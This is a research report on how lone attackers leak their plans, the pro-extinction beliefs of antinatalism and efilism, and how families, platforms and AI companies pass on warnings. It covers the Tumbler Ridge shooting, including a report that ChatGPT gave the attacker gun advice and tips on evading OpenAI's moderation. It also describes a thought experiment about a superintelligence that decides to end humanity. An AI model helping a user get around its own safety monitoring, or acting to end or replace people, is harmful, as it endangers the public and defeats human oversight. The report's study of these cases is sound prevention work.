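# Threat assessment and warning signs in lone attackers who want humanity to end

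## Background: threat assessment, leakage and the wish for human extinction

Threat assessment is the practice of identifying, assessing and managing people who may be moving towards planned violence. Police, schools, employers and the security staff of public figures all do it. They rely heavily on the fact that many people planning an attack tell somebody, even though a single call to the police could end the plan. In the 1990s the US Secret Service studied everyone it knew to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent American since 1949. Fein and Vossekuil (2000), in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*, reported that about two-thirds of these people had spoken or written in a way that suggested they were considering an attack.

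Why attackers leak their plans is less certain. Meloy and O'Toole (2011), in *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment*, doubt that there is a single reason. Some attackers seem to enjoy the excitement or feeling powerful, some want to frighten people, and some are anxious and cannot keep the plan to themselves. Others want an audience. George Sodini, who shot three women dead at a Pittsburgh gym in 2009, had written about his plan on a blog for months and expected people to study his notes after his death. Meloy and O'Toole reject the popular idea that attackers secretly want to be stopped, because they see too little conscience in most of their cases. That is a judgement from case files, though, and nobody has measured it. Fein and Vossekuil do list a wish to be stopped among the motives of people who send threats.

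This report focuses on lone actors, who carry out attacks alone and without direction from a group, though others may have known of the plan or even helped with it. Of the 83 people in the Secret Service study, 67 acted alone. Police can break up a group's plot through an informer or by reading its members' messages, but with a lone actor they usually have to wait until a relative, a friend or a stranger online learns something about the plan.

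Some attackers do not reveal their plans beforehand. As far as the historical record shows, Andrew Kehoe, who bombed the school at Bath, Michigan, in 1927 and killed 45 people, told nobody what he intended to do. People did hear explosions on his farm before the attack, but he had an explanation ready.

### What counts as leakage

Mary Ellen O'Toole of the FBI introduced the word "leakage" in a 2000 study of school shootings. She used it for any clue to feelings, thoughts, fantasies, attitudes or intentions that might signal violence, including doodles and tattoos. In 2011, she and the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy narrowed the definition to communication to a third party, deliberate or not, of an intent to do harm. Maurice Clemmons is an especially clear example. The night before he shot four police officers in a Seattle-area coffee shop in 2009, he told some people to watch television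 the next day because he was going to shoot some cops.

The wider sense of "leakage" is still in use. *Lone-Actor Terrorism Policy Paper 4*, written by Ellis and Pantucci for the London think tank RUSI, applies the term to extreme views as well as to an intention to act. The difference may be tolerable for most kinds of terrorism, but the wider sense is unworkable for people who think humanity should die out, because everyone who argues for that conclusion in public, including several professors, would count as having leaked. In the narrower sense, they leak only when they say that they mean to hurt someone.

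A direct threat, made to the target or to the police, differs from leakage. Meloy and O'Toole illustrate the difference with examples from studies of adolescent mass murderers. "Tomorrow you find out if you live or die" is a direct threat, while "Wouldn't it be fun to kill all those jocks?" is leakage. For attacks on public figures, leakage is the more serious sign. None of the 43 people in the Secret Service study who carried out an attack had sent the target a direct threat beforehand. People who send threats often want what the threat itself will bring, such as attention, help or a frightened recipient. Direct threats predict violence better when the sender and the target are closer, so a threat from a former husband deserves more alarm than the same words from a stranger to a senator.

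Some attackers time a statement, such as a manifesto or a farewell video, for release at the attack. It declares an intent to third parties, but too late for anyone to act on it. Meloy and O'Toole exclude such statements by limiting leakage to what a professional could have discovered before the act. Two of their own examples fit this definition less clearly. Andrew Joseph Stack, who flew a small plane into a tax office in Austin, Texas, in 2010, posted a six-page statement on a website. They call its closing words leakage but don't say when he posted it, and if nobody could have read it before he took off, it does not meet their definition. They also count Sirhan Sirhan's diary, in which he wrote for months that Robert Kennedy must die, though a diary that nobody else reads does not reach a third party. (Sirhan also told a garbage collector of his plan, which plainly qualifies.) *Murder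 of the Universe?* (Pozzoli, 2025) describes a website and recording left by the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025, which raise the same problem of timing.

### From assassins to a general method

The Secret Service took up threat assessment after a handful of incidents that never became news but alarmed the people responsible for protection, as the psychologist Robert Fein recalled in KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* (2011). In two of them, agents intercepted the would-be assassin before the event. The Service's leaders decided that they needed to know how such people behave, so Fein and the agent Bryan Vossekuil ran the Exceptional Case Study Project, a five-year study begun in 1992 that drew on records and on interviews with the attackers. The Service then founded a National Threat Assessment Center to pass the approach on to police forces and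 other public safety bodies.

Fein and Vossekuil's findings contradicted the idea of an assassin "type". Their subjects were men and women aged 16 to 73, nearly half had been to college, and few had ever been arrested for violent crime. Serious mental illness seldom drove the attack and, when present, did not usually prevent competent planning. The subjects were more alike in what they did. They thought about an attack for weeks, months or years, chose among targets, looked into security and got a weapon. Nearly all saw the attack as a means to something, whether fame, revenge, their own death or, in several cases, saving the world.

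In *Threat Assessment*, Borum, Fein and colleagues (1999) turned these findings into a method and contrasted it with two alternatives, one of which was profiling. A profile can help detectives narrow a field of suspects after a crime, but it is a poor way to identify attackers in advance, because almost everyone who fits it will never attack anyone and some attackers will not fit it. A profile limited to men, for example, would have missed Lynette Fromme and Sara Jane Moore, who both tried to kill a president. An assessor therefore asks whether a person's recent behaviour suggests movement along a path towards violence against a particular target, and ignores whether the person fits a profile.

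The other rival approach was the statistical score. Borum and colleagues conceded that for many predictions about people, a formula does as well as an expert's judgement or better. But a formula needs a reasonable base rate, which is the share of a population that has the trait in question. Suppose that one person in 100,000 will carry out an attack, and that a test is right about any individual 99 times in 100. If everyone takes the test, it will probably identify the attacker, but it will also flag about a thousand people who would never have hurt anyone. No realistic improvement in the test would eliminate these false positives, and Borum and colleagues concluded that formulas would probably never be useful for violence this rare.

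Expert judgement has a poor record when it relies on instinct alone. The usual remedy is structured professional judgement, in which a trained person works through a fixed list of factors and then judges the case without adding up a score. Meloy and O'Toole proposed eight "warning behaviours" for such a list, which are patterns of conduct that suggest a rising risk of planned violence. Leakage is one of them, and the list later became one of the two parts of the TRAP-18 assessment instrument. The evidence behind these methods is weaker than their wide use might suggest. The Secret Service studied people who had attacked or nearly attacked, but had no comparison group of people who talked in the same way and then did nothing. Meloy and O'Toole criticise research on leakage in general for the same omission.

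Borum and colleagues designed the method for violence against identifiable targets, such as a president, a supervisor or a former wife. Someone who wants humanity to end has no such target. He may choose something to stand for humanity, as the Palm Springs bomber did when he picked a fertility clinic as a symbol of childbearing. Until he does, an assessor has to rely mostly on the person's beliefs, so it helps to understand them.

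### Antinatalism, promortalism and efilism

Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong to have children. *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* (Häyry and Sukenick, 2024) traces the sentiment back to ancient Greek poets and to the legend of Silenus, who told King Midas that the best thing for mortals is never to be born. Its best-known modern defender is the South African philosopher David Benatar, who published "Why It Is Better Never to Come into Existence" in 1997 and a book on the subject in 2006. His central argument compares a person who exists with one who never will. For the person who exists, pain is bad and pleasure is good. For the one who never exists, the absence of pain is still good, but the absence of pleasure is not bad. The publisher's summary of the book, quoted in The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the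 Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025), gives the reason: "Those who never exist cannot be deprived." Benatar concludes that never existing is better with respect to pain and no worse with respect to pleasure, so every birth is a harm.

Many people, including some antinatalists, find the asymmetry hard to accept. Matti Häyry, a Finnish philosopher, and Amanda Sukenick, an American activist, accept Benatar's conclusion but call the asymmetry "incomprehensible" as a way of persuading anyone. They argue instead that it is wrong to contribute to severe pain or deep anguish, and that a family line that goes on long enough will eventually include someone whose life is truly horrible. They conclude that anyone who starts or continues the line has contributed to that life, however happy their own children turn out to be.

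A convinced antinatalist only has to refrain from having children, and perhaps persuade others to do the same. If everyone agreed, humanity would die out, and antinatalists disagree about how to view that outcome. Benatar thinks extinction may be regrettable but is the best outcome overall. The activist Lawrence Anton wants the movement to oppose procreation without making extinction a goal. Häyry would welcome a voluntary end to the species but rules out a forced one, writing, "I do not advocate involuntary human or wild animal extinction" (quoted in a hostile article, Humanize's *Bioethicist Pushes Human Extinction in Prestigious Journal*, 2024). None of these arguments, which concern people who do not yet exist, is a reason to kill living people.

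Promortalism goes further and holds that it is better for those who exist to cease to exist. Silenus said something similar when he called dying soon the second-best thing. Jiwoon Hwang made the modern case by extending Benatar's reasoning to the dead. He argued that if missing out on pleasure is no loss to someone who never lived, it is no loss to someone who has stopped living. Benatar rejects this extension because he thinks people who already exist have an interest in continuing. *Efilism*, an unfinished encyclopedia draft from Zero Contradictions, describes both positions, but it carries a notice that it may be unreliable, so its wording should be treated with some caution. It also quotes Hwang as denying that his view even permits killing people without their consent. The most obvious danger is that people who believe in promortalism will kill themselves.

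Efilism takes its name from "life" spelled backwards. According to the same draft, Gary Mosher, an American video-maker who calls himself Inmendham, coined the word in 2011 after posting on the theme for some years. That probably explains why Pozzoli dates efilism to the late 2000s and Häyry and Sukenick date it to 2011. Efilists hold that the end of all sentient life, animals included, would be good. Their favourite thought experiment is a red button that makes the whole world disappear, and they say they would press it. Academic philosophers had discussed a similar idea in the mid-twentieth century, when they objected that negative utilitarianism, the theory that we should above all minimise suffering, seemed to favour exterminating the human race. They thought this refuted the theory, but efilists accept both the theory and the extermination.

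Efilists have no settled position on harming others, and Häyry and Sukenick disagree about it in their own book. Häyry would want people's consent before anyone pressed the button. Sukenick, who is an efilist, replies that waiting for human consent does nothing for animals suffering in the wild. Both say they are pursuing rational persuasion. They mention that "militants, even saboteurs or terrorists" might pursue the cause in practice, but they are wary of the idea, which reminds them of a misreading of Nietzsche's superman. Mosher publicly denounced the Palm Springs bombing the day after it happened, but according to the draft by Zero Contradictions, he added in the same video that the end game "will require some unpleasant activity". Pozzoli notes that the main efilist forum on Reddit had a rule against violent speech, but also that several prominent efilists had excused violence or called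 for it. An antinatalist needs a premise from outside antinatalism to justify killing, whereas an efilist who believes that a forced end would be justified is already closer to that conclusion, though most have no means of bringing one about and no evident plan to try.

Writers on the Palm Springs case use these labels loosely. The Intercept treats efilism and antinatalism as two names for one philosophy. In *Killing for Nothing*, Baumgartner (2025) places promortalists beyond efilists and says they favour an early death for all sentient beings "whether voluntarily or involuntarily", while Pozzoli says that promortalism opposes harming others. The bomber called himself a promortalist and then named the victory of efilism as his goal. It is clearest to use antinatalism for views about births, promortalism for views about the deaths of those already alive, and efilism for views about the end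 of sentient life as a whole. "Pro-extinction view" covers any belief that the end of humanity, or of all sentient life, would be good. Efilists hold such a view by definition, and many antinatalists do too, but holding it does not imply a willingness to use violence.

### The solitary AI developer

The hardest case for threat assessment is one person, without colleagues or an employer, who builds or modifies AI systems and wants the result to end or replace humanity. Häyry and Sukenick's antinatalist list of ways in which births might end includes a "benevolent machine", taken from a thought experiment by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. In it, a compassionate superintelligence concludes that humans suffer and are too attached to existence to stop, so it painlessly ends the species. Häyry and Sukenick say they would welcome this, but they don't suggest that anyone build it. A developer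 who wants AI to replace humanity may be motivated by different beliefs, because efilists want to end suffering and machines that can feel would continue it. The attackers in the Secret Service study had to pick a person, find out where that person would be and get a weapon, and each step gave somebody a chance to notice. A developer working at home doesn't need to follow anyone and has no colleagues who might become uneasy. Most of the work also looks like ordinary programming, so most of the evidence could be what the developer tells other people.

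## How often lone attackers reveal their plans, to whom and when

Most lone attackers reveal something before they attack, but often only a belief or a grievance. Published figures for leakage range from under half of attackers to nearly nine in ten, depending on whom the researchers studied and what they counted. Specific warnings are much rarer. Six of the main studies counted them separately, and four of those studies found them in only about a fifth to a quarter of cases.

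### Why the headline figures differ

Much of the research on lone-actor terrorists starts from the dataset in *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014), which covers 119 people who had carried out or planned an attack. In 79% of cases, other people knew of the attacker's commitment to an extremist ideology. In 64%, family or friends knew that he intended terrorism, and in 58%, somebody knew details of his preparations.

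In *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018) selected the 43 of those 119 people whose planning was best documented. They added 12 other cases, most of them Dutch, and coded 198 variables for each person. They found that 86% had told others about their radical convictions. This is not fully independent confirmation of the earlier study, because about three-quarters of the people were also in that study.

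Ellis and Pantucci found a much lower rate, with 46% of the 120 lone actors in their European database leaking their plans, even though they use the wider sense of leakage, which should produce a higher figure. This is likely because they worked from public reports, which often lacked the detail they needed, whereas Schuurman and colleagues deliberately chose people with full records. A remark to a cousin only enters a dataset if a journalist or a police officer hears about it and records it, so 46% is probably too low. The 86% may be too high, since attackers who talked a lot leave more for researchers to find.

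In *What do closed source data tell us about lone-actor terrorist behaviour?*, Gill, Corner and colleagues analysed 49 people who carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism in the UK between 1995 and 2015. Counter-terrorism police in north-west England coded each case from their own files, interviews with the officers involved and, where they existed, psychological reports. Of the 49, 73.5% had said or written that they wanted to hurt others. In 63.3% of cases, there was an identifiable bystander, who typically saw something worrying, such as a man looking at bomb-making manuals at work, but did not know the plan. Only 26.5% had produced letters or public statements of their beliefs, and these did not necessarily mention violence.

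The FBI's 2019 study covers only attacks that took place, carried out by 52 men acting alone in the United States between 1972 and 2015. According to WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019), 96% of them had produced writings or videos for others to see, and in every case someone had expressed concern about the man's behaviour beforehand. But other people knew about his research, planning or preparation in only 25% of cases. HSToday adds that the FBI excluded some cases because information was missing, which probably raises all of these figures a little.

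Mass shooters, most of whom have no political cause, leak somewhat less. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) covers 170 people who carried out public shootings with at least four deaths in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Under the narrow definition of leakage, 79 of them (46.5%) had leaked. Of those 79, only 35 had threatened a shooting, while the other 44 had spoken of violence in general.

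In *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence*, Clemmow, Gill and colleagues (2020) compared 68 American lone-actor terrorists with 115 people who had committed mass murder alone. Using cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups cases with similar features, they sorted the cases into a "high leakage" group and a "low leakage" group. The high leakage group included 82.4% of the terrorists and 58.3% of the mass murderers.

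These figures are not leakage rates. Only 32.5% of the high group had given a warning about the specific event, while 18.3% of the low group had still expressed a desire to hurt others. Across all 183 people, this works out to about 56% who had expressed such a desire and 22% who had given a specific warning. Part of the gap between terrorists and mass murderers may come from the list of indicators, since one of the seven was whether others knew of the attacker's ideology, and many mass murderers have none.

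### Support, intent and specifics

Rose and Morrison (2021), in *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists*, separate three kinds of leakage that headline figures often combine. "Support" is approval of extremist violence, a violent group or earlier attackers. For example, one man in their sample posted on Facebook that he supported Islamic State and its leader. "Intent" is a sign that the person means to commit violence himself, as when another man declared, "I will kill people this month". "Specifics" are details of the research, plans or preparations for a particular attack. A third man gave such details when he described wanting to bomb police stations, and how.

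The sample consists of 31 people convicted in American courts over attacks or plots between 2014 and 2019. All were inspired by Islamic State but had no orders from it. Only 12 acted entirely alone, and the rest belonged to pairs or trios. Of the 31, 26 leaked at least one kind of information: 23 leaked their support, 25 their intent and 20 specifics.

The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 180 people who carried out 173 attacks between 2016 and 2020. Before the attack, 76% of them had behaved or communicated in a way that concerned others, and 57% had made an observer fear for somebody's safety. These figures show how often people noticed that something was wrong, but they are not rates of leakage because they include concerning behaviour of any kind.

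The table lists broad signals next to specific ones. Percentages for Rose and Morrison and for Clemmow and colleagues are recalculated as shares of each study's whole sample.

| Study | Sample | Broad signal | Specific signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues | 119 lone-actor terrorists, including plotters | 79%: others knew of extremist commitment; 64%: family or friends knew of intent | 58%: somebody knew details of preparation |
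| Schuurman and colleagues | 55 lone-actor terrorists, including plotters | 86%: shared convictions; about 33%: spoke of an unspecified attack | 26%: revealed specific intentions |
| Ellis and Pantucci | 120 European lone actors, including plotters | 46%: revealed extreme views or intent | not separated |
| Gill and colleagues | 49 UK lone actors in police files, including plotters | 73.5%: expressed a desire to hurt others | not separated |
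| Rose and Morrison | 31 US cases inspired by Islamic State, mostly plotters | 74%: support; 81%: intent | 65%: details of the plan |
| FBI, in WaterISAC | 52 US lone attackers | 96%: writings or videos for others | 25%: somebody knew of research, planning or preparation |
| Clemmow and colleagues | 68 US lone-actor terrorists and 115 mass murderers | 56%: expressed a desire to hurt others | 22%: gave an event-specific warning |
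| Peterson and colleagues | 170 US mass shooters | 46.5%: communicated an intent to do harm | 21%: threatened a shooting |

The specific signals differ somewhat from row to row. Knowing that a man has bought materials is not the same as hearing whom he means to kill, and Peterson and colleagues would count "I'm going to shoot the place up" even without a date. Still, four of the six figures lie between 21% and 26%.

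The two high figures have plausible explanations. In Rose and Morrison's sample, 22 of the 31 people had been talking to undercover FBI agents or informants, who had good reason to ask about plans. When one man told an informant he wanted to shoot up a Hindu temple, the informant asked when he was thinking of doing it. The 58% in *Bombing Alone* covers anyone who knew details of the preparations, which may include helpers, and the sample includes plots that never became attacks.

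The figures for stated support are of little use in assessing people with pro-extinction views, because peaceful antinatalists and efilists say the same things in public. If an attacker with such views resembled the attackers in most of these studies, the chance of a specific warning would be roughly one in four. That comparison is loose, because none of the studies has a separate category for such attackers, and the FBI put 19% of its cases under "other".

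### Who hears, and through which channel

Attackers tend to express support publicly online but discuss their plans privately, in spoken conversation. In Rose and Morrison's sample, 78% of those who leaked support did so on the internet, compared with 44% of those who leaked intent and 35% of those who leaked specifics. Nobody stated an intention on Twitter, the most public platform in the study. Attackers revealed intent and specifics mainly to people they believed were fellow supporters. Only 10 of the 26 leakers revealed anything to family or friends.

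Schuurman and colleagues similarly found that 71% of attackers who revealed a specific intention did so offline, whereas attackers revealed a vague wish to attack somebody as often online as offline.

*Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet* (Gill, 2019) gives the fullest breakdown of whom lone attackers tell about their plans. The slides do not give the number of attackers who leaked, but the percentages fit a group of 74. About 69% leaked by speaking to somebody and 18% through social media, with letters, emails and websites making up most of the rest. Friends were the most common audience, at 36.5%, followed by accomplices and strangers at 23% each, law enforcement at 20%, family at 15%, partners at 9.5%, colleagues at 8% and mental health staff at 7%. Some attackers told more than one kind of person. In Gill's data on a wider set of British terrorism offenders, not all of them lone actors,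 only 5% had signalled a planned attack online.

Peterson and colleagues found that, of 79 mass shooters who leaked their plans, 15 had told a co-worker or boss and 14 a wife or girlfriend. Five had told a bartender or waitress, three a mental health professional and two the police. Two-thirds leaked in person and only 13% online.

Where attackers reveal their plans also varies with ideology. In Ellis and Pantucci's database, religiously inspired attackers directed 45% of their leakage to friends or family. Right-wing attackers directed 18% to friends or family and 41% to the internet, where they posted openly on extremist forums and their own pages. One told readers of a far-right forum to watch television on Sunday because he would be the star. Monitoring only the internet would therefore miss a different share of the leakage from each movement.

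These figures may understate the share of leakage that happens online today, because Peterson and colleagues' cases go back to 1966 and most of Schuurman and colleagues' cases predate 2011. Rose and Morrison's sample covers attackers who were active between 2014 and 2019. Of the 26 who leaked, 21 leaked something online, but most still shared the details of their plans only in conversation. The overall rate of leakage among mass shooters rose only slightly, from 43.5% before 1999 to 48.5% from 1999 onwards, so social media seems to have changed where people leak more than whether they do.

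Of the mass shooters aged 20 or under, 18 of 21 had leaked their plans, compared with 61 of 149 older ones. Shooters at schools below college level leaked in 12 of 13 cases, usually to a peer, a girlfriend or an acquaintance. Peterson and colleagues also cite a Secret Service study of 37 school shootings, which found that at least one other person knew beforehand in 81% of them. Much of the optimism about leakage comes from schools, where attackers are teenagers surrounded by other teenagers, and it may not be justified for a man of 35 who lives alone. However, Ellis and Pantucci found no link between age and leakage among European lone actors.

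Peterson and colleagues also tested two explanations of why mass shooters leak. If leakage is a cry for help, it should be more common among shooters with a history of suicidal feelings or counselling. If it is a bid for fame, it should go with signs such as leaving a manifesto or studying earlier shootings. Shooters who had received counselling had about 7 times the odds of leaking, and those who had been suicidal before the attack had 3.7 times the odds. The paper reports no association with fame-seeking once other factors are taken into account. (One of its tables does give a large effect for a fame-seeking motive, but the numbers are identical to those for age, so this looks like a misprint.)

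Peterson and colleagues conclude that revealing plans is better described as a cry for help. This fits poorly with Meloy and O'Toole's view that attackers do not secretly want anyone to stop them. The evidence for a cry for help is also indirect. The estimate for counselling is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 2 to 25, and people who have had counselling may just leave fuller records.

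### How long before the attack

Schuurman and colleagues found that leakage began years before the attack on average, with attackers revealing their convictions first and their intent later. Most practical preparation began only after that. Attackers tended to choose their target last, so the earliest leakage is bound to be vague about the target. Direct threats to the target came about 5.2 months before the attack on average.

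Schuurman and colleagues call their timings suggestive. Dates were often missing or approximate, and when a source gave only a range, they used the earliest likely date, which makes the warning period look longer. Gill reports that 32% of leakage happens within a week of the attack. Both findings could be true if attackers talk about their beliefs for years but about the attack itself only near the end. This is a guess, because Gill does not break his figure down by the kind of leakage.

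Of the attackers in Gill's data who leaked their plans, 40.5% did so only once, while about 30% did so five times or more. A friend who has heard the same threat every month for a year can tell whether it is becoming more detailed, which a stranger who hears it once cannot judge.

Some attackers reveal their plans too late for anyone to act. Robert Bowers, who murdered 11 people at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018, leaked only in a post one minute before he attacked. Yet in *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026) looked back at his case and found 72% of the TRAP-18 indicators. A dataset that records only whether an attacker leaked counts his post the same as a warning to a brother six months ahead. Schuurman and colleagues name Anders Breivik and Ted Kaczynski as exceptions who took care not to leak.

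### Whom the samples leave out

All of these samples consist of people who attacked or whom the police caught preparing to, which can distort the figures in either direction. If police find plotters because the plotters talk, a sample with many foiled plots will contain too many people who revealed their plans. A sample of completed attacks will contain too few, because it leaves out everyone whose leakage led to an arrest in time.

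Including plots that police stopped may greatly raise the measured rate of leakage. In Rose and Morrison's dataset, 26 of the 31 people (84%) leaked. Of the five who began their attacks, two (40%) had leaked, though five people are far too few for a reliable percentage.

Only 2 of the 26 leakers began an attack, compared with 3 of the 5 people who did not leak, a statistically significant difference. This does not establish that leakage allowed the police to stop the others, because 22 of the 26 leakers had been in contact with the FBI and none of the five non-leakers had. Rose and Morrison did not record whether the leakage or the contact came first, and they accept that they cannot tell whether leakage attracted the agents or the agents prompted it. Friends and relatives of some defendants have argued that the FBI manipulated the defendants into saying things they would never otherwise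 have said. People who talk freely may also be less determined to begin with.

It is also unclear whether telling a supposed fellow supporter counts as leakage or is just planning. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a systematic review, sets out a definition that would exclude much of this, because it requires that people who might disapprove of the offence could have observed the behaviour early enough to intervene. Rose and Morrison reply that most of their subjects had also leaked to the public, family or friends. Without the cases in which someone leaked only to supposed sympathisers or the FBI, 22 of the 31 (71%) would still count as leakers.

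That is a fair defence of the overall rate, but a much weaker one of the figure on specifics, because the 22 still include a man who discussed his bomb with an informant but whose Facebook posts only praised Islamic State.

Studies that rely on public sources have a problem with missing information. Clemmow and colleagues coded an indicator as absent whenever they lacked enough evidence that it was present, so some of their "no" answers mean "unknown". They defend the method by citing comparable results that Gill and colleagues obtained from closed sources. Those results are reassuring about the data on terrorists, but they do not cover mass murderers. Police files are also incomplete. If a mother heard her son's plan and never admitted it to anyone, neither the files nor the newspapers will show that she knew.

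Hindsight tends to inflate estimates of how often attackers reveal their plans. Rose and Morrison acknowledge that warning signs are easier to identify after an attack, and that a researcher who expects to find leakage may accept weak evidence for it. A remark like "You'll hear about me one day" seems ominous in a court file, but nobody would remember it if a colleague had said it and gone on to do nothing.

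The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. *The Base Rate Study* shows that researchers can build one for some risk factors. It compares lone-actor terrorists with a general population sample of 2,108 people and finds, for example, that the terrorists were more likely to have criminal convictions or be unemployed. But it compares people's backgrounds, circumstances and exposure to extremism. A comparable study of leakage would have to start with people who had told somebody they meant to kill, and follow them to see what they did.

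Gill's team collected 2,118 threats to British politicians and royals and checked which senders later approached the target. Threats made online were almost twice as likely to lead to an approach as those made offline, which contradicts the idea that people who threaten online are just "keyboard warriors". This is only indirect evidence about leakage before attacks, because an approach is not an attack and a threat sent to its target is not leakage.

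### What "64% leaked" does not mean

The 64% in *Bombing Alone* is the share of known attackers and plotters whose family or friends knew of their intent. Someone who hears a relative say something frightening needs to know how many people who say such things go on to attack. A study of attackers can't show this because it leaves out people who said similar things and did nothing. Schuurman and colleagues note that far more people make such threats than carry them out. If 100 people said such things and did nothing for every attacker who said them, only about 1% of the people who said them would attack, and the 64% would be the same.

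The 64% figure does not show how many attacks police could stop, because some of the 119 people were plotters they had already stopped. Preventing the other attacks would have required someone to understand the remark and report it in time, and the police to act on the report. Gill's slides list what followed when lone-actor terrorists leaked their plans. In 17.6% of cases, somebody reported the plotter and the police arrested him before he could attack. In 5.4% the warning came too late, and in 9.5% the person who heard the plan helped him. In about another 14%, the police knew but either took no further action or failed to prevent the attack.

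Those figures probably miss some successes. If a father talks his son out of a plan early on, for example, there is no conviction and researchers don't code the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Lone Offender*, which summarises the FBI study, describes lone attacks as difficult to predict but possibly preventable if people recognise and report worrying behaviour early. Prevention could clearly improve, because in the most common outcome on Gill's list, at 37.8%, the attacker leaked and nobody acted.

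## Getting a warning to someone who can act: families, online platforms and AI companies

A warning is only useful if it reaches someone who can assess the person and respond. People who leak their intentions mostly tell a friend, a relative or someone they believe is an ally, who then has to decide whether to tell anyone else. Online platforms and AI companies now receive warnings too. The staff they employ to look for these warnings know little about users' lives offline and have to pick out a few dangerous people from a huge number of users.

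### Why relatives and friends stay silent

People who hear about a planned attack often don't believe it, or believe it but think there is still time. Pollack, Modzeleski and Rooney found both responses in *Prior Knowledge of Potential School-Based Violence* (2008), a small interview study of students who had known that a schoolmate was planning an attack, some of whom had come forward. Students who got on well with the adults at their school were more willing to report, while some who kept quiet had expected a bad reaction.

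Adults worry more about what will happen to the person they report. For *Community Reporting Thresholds* (2017), Thomas, Grossman and colleagues asked people in Britain what they would do if someone close to them became involved in violent extremism. Most would go to the authorities only as a last resort, after trying to dissuade the person and asking relatives or community figures for help. If they did report, they wanted to speak to a local police officer face to face, and few liked the idea of a hotline. The situations were imagined, and people may behave differently in a real case.

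Friends may notice a change before the family does. Williams, Horgan and Evans (2016) found in *The Critical Role of Friends in Networks for Countering Violent Extremism* that friends also hold back from reporting because they fear damaging the friendship. This suggests that people would report earlier if they could ask for advice without starting a criminal investigation and were told what would happen next.

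Pro-extinction views probably make it harder for families to decide whether to warn someone. A sister who has listened for years to arguments that humanity should die out may take "I'm going to do something about it" as more of the same. She may also worry more about suicide than about an attack, and with a promortalist she would usually be right. A crisis line or a doctor is then a sensible first call, provided whoever answers also asks whether the person has thought of hurting anyone else.

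Members of an online forum often don't know who the person they are worried about is. They can report a post, but a moderator may just delete it without passing the warning on. They may also fear that the police will take an interest in everyone on the forum. Even so, a peaceful efilist who reads the forum every day is better placed than almost any outsider to notice that another member has moved from arguing to planning.

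### Banning a forum

Reddit banned r/efilism, a forum with more than 10,000 members, after the Palm Springs bombing. Some prominent efilists had defended violence, so one could reasonably argue that the forum exposed lonely and suicidal people to incitement.

Research on earlier bans gives that case some support. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied two hate forums that Reddit closed in 2015. More of their users than expected left the site, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two other banned communities to the websites their members set up afterwards. Both communities shrank and attracted fewer newcomers, but members of one became more hostile.

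Neither study covers efilists or measures violence. A ban probably makes the few people who are already dangerous harder to spot, because those who remain committed move to smaller places where fewer members disagree with them and fewer outsiders read what they post. The members most likely to report a threat are probably also the least likely to follow them there. A ban probably also prevents some people from ever encountering these ideas. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

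A platform can reduce the loss by reviewing a forum for specific threats before closing it and by keeping the records. Canada's Bill C-34, which is still before Parliament, would require something close to this record-keeping. Under its published text, a large social media service that removes violent extremist content or content that incites violence would have to preserve it for a year and then normally destroy it.

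### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

A case with no known connection to pro-extinction views raises the hardest questions about company reporting. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at a school before killing herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that about two dozen other people were injured.

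Eight months earlier, over several days in June 2025, she had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police and that management decided against it. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company. A spokesperson later said the activity had not met the threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

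She then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it did not detect her. In a letter to Canadian ministers, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company discovered the second account only after police released the attacker's name. The company then gave the account to the police.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, and 30 people who were at the shooting filed further complaints in September. Both sets of complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the June conversations to be a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The September complaints add that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that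 it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved, and denied that public relations played any part. His statement, as quoted, does not address whether the investigators had recommended a referral. British Columbia has also sued, and Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* describes the same allegation that leadership rejected a staff recommendation.

The disagreement may come from the word "imminent". A person can be a credible threat without being about to attack, and very few attackers would seem about to attack eight months beforehand. Attackers tend to choose a target and start preparing late, so a company that waits for signs of an imminent attack loses most of the time in which a family, a doctor or the police could help.

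In a court filing made public on 7 December, OpenAI defended ChatGPT's behavior, accusing the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and saying that ChatGPT had refused over 1,800 of her prompts and had urged her over 500 times to get professional help, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Mother Jones, however, reported that ChatGPT had given her advice about guns and about avoiding OpenAI's moderation. Even if OpenAI's totals are right, hundreds of refusals are a reason for a person to review an account, and a recommendation to seek help has no effect if the user ignores it and nobody else knows that she needs help.

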